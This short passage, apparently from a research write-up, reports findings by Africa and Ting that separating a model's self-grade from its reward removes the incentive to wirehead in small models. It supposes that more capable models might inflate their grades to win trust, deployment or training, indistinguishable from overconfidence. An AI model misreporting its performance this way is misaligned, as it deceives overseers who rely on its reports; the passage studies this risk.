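Africa and Ting conclude that, for models of this size, separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead. They don't expect this to be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or train on its outputs, even if the grade has no effect on its reward. In the Honest condition, such a model would look the same as a merely overconfident one.
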